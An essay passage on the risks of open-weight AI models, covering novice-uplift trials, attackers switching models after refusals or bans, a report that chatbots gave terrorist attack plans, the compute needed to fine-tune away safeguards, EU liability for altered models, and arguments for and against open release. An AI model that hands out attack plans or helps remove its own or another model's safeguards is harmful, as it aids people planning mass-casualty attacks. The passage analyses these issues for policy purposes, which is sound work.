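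In the Active Site trial, leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. By late 2026 the best open models have probably caught up with those models on most tests, so the trial is now some evidence about what people can do with a model they download for free. The same caveat applies, since the trial's results did not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

There is little evidence about which models attackers choose. The platform behind the chikungunya project used another company's model for questions that Claude would refuse, so some people do switch. But its operator kept returning to Claude after being banned, and the rocket builders in Yemen returned to it after a failed test. The espionage group also chose Claude. Hosted models are more capable and easier to use, and running a large open model requires expensive hardware or a rented server.

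Many attackers may not need to switch to open-weight models. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, writes that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in November 2026. These included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which filters against biological and chemical weapons may not cover. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, also told Juelich that the group began using AI years ago. A commentary in War on the Rocks nevertheless predicts that freely available models will drive many terrorism risks, because they are effective, though less powerful, and generally receive less scrutiny.

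The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), co-author Casper explains that the paper defines a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. He expects that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one.

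The prediction that attackers will not use a well-protected hosted model supports the idea that strong filters push the danger elsewhere, but it is harder to disprove than it looks. After an attack, almost any model that had helped would look poorly protected. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to rate each hosted model's safeguards before any attack.

Filters on hosted models still seem worth having. They stop people who lack the skill or patience to switch to an open model, and they delay attackers' access to the most capable models. Companies that run open models for paying customers could use the same filters and account checks. Many people use open models through such companies, so this would restore some of the lost protection, though not against anyone with the hardware to run the models themselves.

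### Who answers for an altered model under EU law

The developer of an open model that poses systemic risk must comply with Article 55 despite the Act's exemptions for open-source models. It must therefore consider before release how people might alter the model. It is harder to determine when someone who alters the model takes on a developer's duties.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing safeguards takes far less. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, or roughly 0.06%. Reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as many tokens.

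Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue for combining the computing power test with an assessment of whether the alteration adds a new risk or worsens an existing one. A small change that removed a model's refusals could then count as substantial, while a large one that taught it Estonian might not. This approach fits the problem much better but is harder to apply, because a company can measure its computing power but may misjudge the risk in good faith.

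They would use the same dividing line to decide who is liable for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Under their proposal, anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act would also become a new manufacturer under the directive. The original developer generally wouldn't be liable for a fault caused only by the alteration, unless it had failed, for example, to warn about known limitations.

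Suppose a clinic's supplier fine-tunes an open model to give advice on medication, and the altered model recommends a dangerous dose in answer to a question. Hacker and Holweg want the original developer to test the base model in general conditions and the supplier to test the altered model in its intended use. If someone has kept a copy of the base model, investigators can ask it the same question. A safe answer would suggest that the supplier's changes caused the fault.

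Their other proposals include a public database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small companies. All of this suits businesses that want to obey the law, but it has little effect on an anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards, uploads it and disappears. The EU's ban on undressing apps has the same limit. It treats that person as the provider of a new system, and it exempts the original provider where producing the forbidden images requires "significant technical modification". In that case, no one can be held responsible for the model if the person can't be found.

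Platforms that host altered models are much easier to find than the people who alter them. The platforms can't be sure what every upload does, but they can remove models advertised as unrestricted weapons advisers or image generators for abuse. Requiring them to do so would probably achieve more than refining the definition of a provider, at least against deliberate misuse.

### The case for openness

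Open models let outsiders check developers' claims. The October 2026 criticism of data filtering was possible because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models, which let anyone test the result. Bengio and colleagues add that open release helps people find flaws and lets groups with little money adapt models, for instance to minority languages. A developer could instead give vetted researchers private access to the weights, but it would then decide who could check its claims.

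Open-weight models also support competition. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so without open ones every business, university and government would depend on a handful of companies. Anthropic's vetting of scientists is one example of the power this would give those companies. The argument is strong for most models but weaker for the few that could provide serious help with weapons, because a competitive market doesn't require everyone to have those abilities.

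People can also run an open model on their own computers. A doctor can use it with patient records, and a lawyer with privileged documents, without sending anything to a company that might store and read them. The same privacy protects someone who makes abuse images or plans an attack. Society accepts that trade-off for ordinary computers, but an open model can also help an attacker find out what went wrong in a failed experiment.

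A model can do more than repeat what a search would find. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models helped novices with biology tasks far more than the internet alone did. Defenders of openness often say that the dangerous information is already online, and O'Brien and colleagues make a related point about their own filter, that a model may not add much if an attacker has to find the missing information for it. This reasoning is plausible for simple facts, but less so for tasks like those in the study.

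### The case for conditions on release

Because nobody can recall a published model, a developer needs stronger evidence of safety than for a hosted one. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly if it has shown that the model is safe enough. For example, a developer could first offer a new model as a hosted service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the problems are manageable.

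A delay gives defenders time and inconveniences most users little. However, the developer can't learn from it what attackers will do once they can retrain the model, so it would also need a test like OpenAI's. If every developer had to spend millions of dollars on such a test, only large companies could release open-weight models, which would destroy much of the competition that openness is supposed to create. The requirement should therefore apply only to models near the frontier, and a public body could run the tests for smaller developers.

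Critics also argue that conditions in one country let developers in another take over the market. This is a real concern because Chinese developers have become particularly important providers of open models, as Bengio and colleagues note. If the United States or the EU stopped its own companies from releasing a model while an equally capable Chinese one was available, it would take a choice away from users while barely hindering attackers. But a condition can still matter when a model would be clearly more dangerous than any open one, because an early release gives every attacker the new ability at once. China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks, so an agreement limited to weapons isn't hopeless.

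How strict the conditions should be depends partly on what people fear most. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* expresses more concern about humans losing control of AI than about weapons, and says that this largely determines the verdict on open release. It still considers various measures to reduce the weapons risk easily worthwhile. Data filtering is a good candidate because it is inexpensive, seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities, and makes an open model less useful to someone who only knows how to ask questions.
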